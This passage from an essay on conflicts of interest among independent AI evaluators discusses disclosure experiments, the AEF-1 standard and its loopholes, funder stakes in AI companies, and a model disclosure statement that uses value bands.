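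Disclosure doesn't reduce what the reviewer could lose. If a harsh report cuts the tender price by 5%, the example reviewer loses $225,000 whether or not the reviewer discloses the shares. Readers also have to judge for themselves how much the shares influenced the findings, and in which direction.

### The coin jar experiment

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known test of disclosure, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, in 2005. They assigned 147 students to be estimators or advisers. The estimators saw six jars of coins briefly, from about three feet away, and guessed the value of the coins in each. They earned more for accurate guesses. The advisers could examine the jars closely, and each sent an estimator a suggested value.

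In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimators guessed high, and the estimators in one of these groups knew about that incentive.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
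| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4.00. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only $2.67 more, so their estimates rose by $1.33. They earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict, and their advisers earned more.

The researchers suggested that advisers may give more biased advice because they expect it to be discounted, and because they may feel freer to exaggerate once the other person has been warned. In a 2011 follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, they found support for both explanations. They also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. A review body can apply this by publishing any judgement from someone with equity beside one from someone without it.

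Later experiments show that the harm from disclosure depends on the setting. Sunita Sah reported in 2019 that disclosure made advisers less biased where professional norms clearly put the client first, as in medicine. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could avoid a conflict often did so when they would otherwise have to disclose it. A reviewer with listed shares can avoid the conflict by selling them, but a former employee waiting for a tender offer can't.

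Expert readers don't reliably adjust correctly for a disclosed conflict. In a 2012 experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, 269 doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. Their odds of prescribing a drug were about half as high when industry had paid for the trial as when the US government had, even if the trial was rigorous. In a later experiment at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues gave some peer reviewers the authors' conflict disclosures and withheld them from others. The disclosures made no detectable difference to the reviewers' ratings of about 1,500 manuscripts.

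None of these experiments involved reviewers of AI systems, who have professional reputations to protect and usually describe tests that others can repeat. But when a company redacts the evidence, readers are in much the same position as the estimators, because they get a conclusion from someone who has examined evidence they can't examine themselves.

### What AEF-1 requires

AI evaluators helped write AEF-1, the main standard for disclosing their own conflicts. The AI Evaluator Forum published it in December 2025 as its minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The forum is a network of evaluators that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that METR staff contributed to the standard.

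AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Its terms on conflicts of interest cover four main points:

1. The company whose system is under review must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator.
2. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
3. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. These include a competitor's stake in the evaluator and direct equity held by the evaluator, its staff, or their spouses, partners and dependents.
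4. The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, written to meet the second requirement, defines direct equity as a holding tied to one company's value, which excludes diversified funds. Transluce goes beyond disclosure by recusing anyone with a "significant financial interest" in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. It gives no figure for "significant", so an outsider can't tell whether $20,000 of stock would require recusal.

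In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It lists arrangements an evaluation organization should avoid, such as being owned by an AI company, having other significant business with AI companies, or receiving pay that depends on its findings. An individual evaluator's shares fall only under the letter's general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts.

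### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

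According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the work and used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyze data.

The evaluator in job talks with Anthropic worked on this assessment, but as Bak-Coleman points out, METR answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. The answer is literally correct, because someone discussing a job with a company doesn't yet work there. METR also appears to have disclosed the talks itself, since Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of METR's report for them.

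To judge how much an evaluator's job talks matter, a reader needs to know when the talks began, whether the job would come with equity and what the evaluator contributed. Bot Mutiny reported that METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, so one person could have done a large part of the work.

Even with those details, a reader might not know which way to adjust the estimate. METR said that a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised it, which left plenty of room for judgement. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, and METR's finding made that claim look too modest. That is weak evidence against a bias in Anthropic's favor. But Anthropic's chief executive had been warning about this acceleration since September, so the company may have welcomed a high estimate.

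*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a useful test from METR's conflict policy. Staff should write down every potential conflict and how the person concerned contributed, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". An evaluator's job talks with the company under review probably fail that test. It would have been safer to take the evaluator off the project as soon as the talks began.

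METR has also disclosed powers that a company did not use. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, without altering any conclusion. Readers still benefit from knowing about the veto, because a reviewer may soften criticism when the company can block publication.

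### Gaps in the checklist

Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, published two critiques of the forum in late 2026. After the first, people involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1. His second critique, published on 3 December, is about AEF-1's loopholes. None of the evaluators seems to have published a detailed reply in the two days since, but AEF-1's wording and the evaluators' own policies answer some of his points.

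Bak-Coleman first objects that AEF-1's employment question has no look-back period. The journal PNAS treats interests from the 48 months before a paper's submission as relevant. The example reviewer left the company 18 months ago, so PNAS would expect a disclosure, but an evaluator with the same history could correctly answer "No" to AEF-1's question.

He gives two real cases. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and contributed to a METR report evaluating OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent employment. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and later co-authored a Transluce report evaluating one of its models. Neither case shows that the person still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but a look-back question would at least have prompted someone to check whether he did.

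He is right about the question but less clearly right about the standard as a whole, because AEF-1 also requires evaluators to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Recent employment and a pending job offer both fit that description. But evaluators have to notice such ties without a prompt, and a reader who sees only a "No" may assume there is nothing else to know. The forum could fix this by replacing "simultaneously" with "now or in the past four years" and adding a question about job offers and talks.

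The gap for relatives is narrower than the one for past employment. AEF-1 covers the direct equity of a spouse, an unmarried partner or a dependent, but has no specific question about a brother, a parent or a financially independent daughter. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and starts an organization that evaluates it. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job with new equity. The checklist would not reveal any of this, although the general duty to disclose might.

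Evaluators could disclose any relative's or housemate's holding that they know about and that is large enough to matter to them. Listing every cousin's investments would be excessive. Evaluators should also disclose any equity they have given away in the past four years, which would include the gift to the sister.

Friendships are harder to disclose on a form than equity. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR also works from a shared research center that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if auditors' rules applied to it. METR deserves credit for the statement, but the statement covers its staff in general. Someone reading a particular report would want to know whether the person who wrote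 its main finding shares a house with an employee of the company being evaluated.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but allows the assessment. The announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Disclosure may be enough if the stake is too small to give Anthropic any influence, but an evaluator controlled by one developer should not assess that developer's rival.

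### When a funder owns the shares

An evaluator may own no shares but depend on a donor who owns many. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets such donors' stakes go undisclosed. The standard's general wording could arguably cover a major donor's stake, but donors are easy to overlook in a checklist about an evaluator's staff and owners.

Critics most often mention the stake held by Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In a hostile post on X, Bass (2026) put the foundation's Anthropic stock at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million early in 2025. The post is partisan, but the growth is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. The same growth would turn $500 million into about $7.8 billion, before allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued in between.

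The post's conclusion that METR is on Anthropic's payroll does not follow, and it conflicts with METR's account of its funding. Good Ventures is not on METR's published list of supporters. But the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose donors are not listed, so some of the foundation's money could reach METR indirectly.

Two supporters that METR does name, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, have clearer links to Anthropic. The fund's main donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. METR's funding statement does not mention these investments or whether either man still holds them.

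METR's published ban on donations from employees of frontier developers does not mention former employees, who may own just as much stock. Transluce accepts employees' money and reports how much it receives. In 2025 it got 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. Transluce counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so if someone resigned in March and donated shares in April, neither figure would include the donation.

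Apollo Research has a third policy. It generally charges a market price to the companies it works for, and it refuses other grants or investments from any company it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Each of these policies leaves a different financial tie in place, and a reader who sees only the word "independent" cannot tell which.

Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies the panel assessed.

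A funder's stake usually affects an individual reviewer less than the reviewer's own shares do. Suppose a foundation has half its money in one developer and gives an evaluator $5 million a year. If a harsh report cuts the developer's share price by 5%, the foundation loses 2.5% of its money. If it then reduced all its grants in proportion, the evaluator would lose $125,000 a year. The example reviewer would personally lose almost twice as much from the same fall in share price.

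The bigger danger is that a displeased donor could withdraw the whole $5 million. But many of these donors support evaluators because they worry about AI, and may want harsh reports when the evidence justifies them. Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, but those vehicles still have more to give away when the company does well.

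An evaluator should name every donor who provides more than, say, 5% of its income, and ask each one whether they hold stakes in the company under review or its direct rivals. If a pooled fund will not identify its large donors, the evaluator should say so in the report.

### A model statement for the example reviewer

If the body puts factual questions about Company A to the example reviewer, its report has to explain who answered them. A vague disclosure might read:

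> One contributor previously worked in the AI industry and may hold financial interests in AI companies. We have managed these in line with our policy.

The table sets parts of that statement beside a more useful version. The dates and the reviewer's role are invented.

| Point | Vague version | Model version |
|---|---|---|
| Company | "AI companies" | Company A, which built the model under review. The contributor worked there until June 2025 and has no stake in its direct rivals. |
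| Type of equity | "Financial interests" | Common shares and vested stock options. |
| Value | Nothing | $2.5 million to $5 million, using the last tender price, as of 1 December 2026. |
| Restrictions | Nothing | Company A must approve any sale. The contributor could not take part in the last tender offer, which was open only to current staff. |
| Next possible sale | Nothing | No date set. The company expects to hold a tender offer in mid-2027 that includes former staff and covers up to 40% of their shares. |
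| Limits on speech | Nothing | The contributor signed a non-disparagement clause. Company A ended it in writing on 3 November 2026 and cannot cancel the equity because of this report. The contributor still may not publish trade secrets. |
| Future rewards | Nothing | No job offer, job talks or promised grant from Company A. |
| Role | "Contributor" | Answered 14 written questions about how Company A stores and approves safety tests. Did not see the results or any draft. |
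| Steps taken | "Managed" | Two people without equity checked the answers against company records. They could not confirm answers 6 and 11, which the report marks. |

A reader of the vague version cannot tell whether the contributor owns part of Company A or part of a rival, and those two interests could bias the contributor in opposite directions. The phrase "may hold" also leaves open whether the body ever asked. "Managed" could mean that the contributor sold everything, left the room for one vote or only filled in a form.

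The most serious omission is the person's role. Without it, a reader has to either distrust the whole report or ignore the conflict. With the model disclosure, the reader can concentrate on answers 6 and 11. If answer 6 was that Company A keeps every failed test, and the main finding depends on it, the reader knows where the report is weakest.

The disclosure statement belongs beside the summary of the findings, because few people read an appendix. The reviewing body should update the statement if the contributor sells shares, receives a grant or starts job talks within a year of publication.

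### Privacy and value bands

Publishing someone's exact wealth can expose them to fraud, harassment or unwelcome requests from relatives. It can also embarrass a spouse who never agreed to take part in the review. Some good candidates would refuse the work for these reasons. The body needs to know the exact holding to decide what the reviewer may do, but the public usually does not.

The model statement gives the holding's value as a band, so readers have a rough idea of the incentive. It leaves out the number of shares because anyone could multiply that by the tender price to work out the value. If the holding is worth $2.5 million to $5 million, a 5% fall in value would cost the reviewer $125,000 to $250,000. The US government's public form uses a band of $1 million to $5 million, which would widen that range to $50,000 to $250,000. A statement that the holding is worth "more than $1 million"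 sets no upper limit.

Bands work well if the top one is high enough. Given how much stock early employees of frontier companies can own, a scale that stops at "over $5 million" would put a $6 million holding in the same band as a $600 million one. A body could split that band into bands starting at $5 million, $25 million and $100 million. It should also state the share price and date it used. If Company A's next tender price is $300, the example reviewer's equity will be worth $7.45 million and move into a higher band.

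It is less clear whether the body should publish the fraction of the person's wealth that the equity makes up. The fraction shows how much a loss would hurt the person, but together with the value band it can reveal the household's finances. For example, if a holding of $2.5 million to $5 million is more than half of someone's wealth, they have less than $10 million in total, and if it is less than a tenth, they have more than $25 million. The body can keep the fraction private for a person who only supplied facts. If it has granted the person a waiver to judge the model, it should publish the fraction, because the waiver decision may depend on it.

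An independent ethics adviser should see the full figures in every case and confirm in the report that the band is correct. If a contributor won't let the body publish even a band, the body can use their answers to decide which company records to request, but it should base its findings only on those records.
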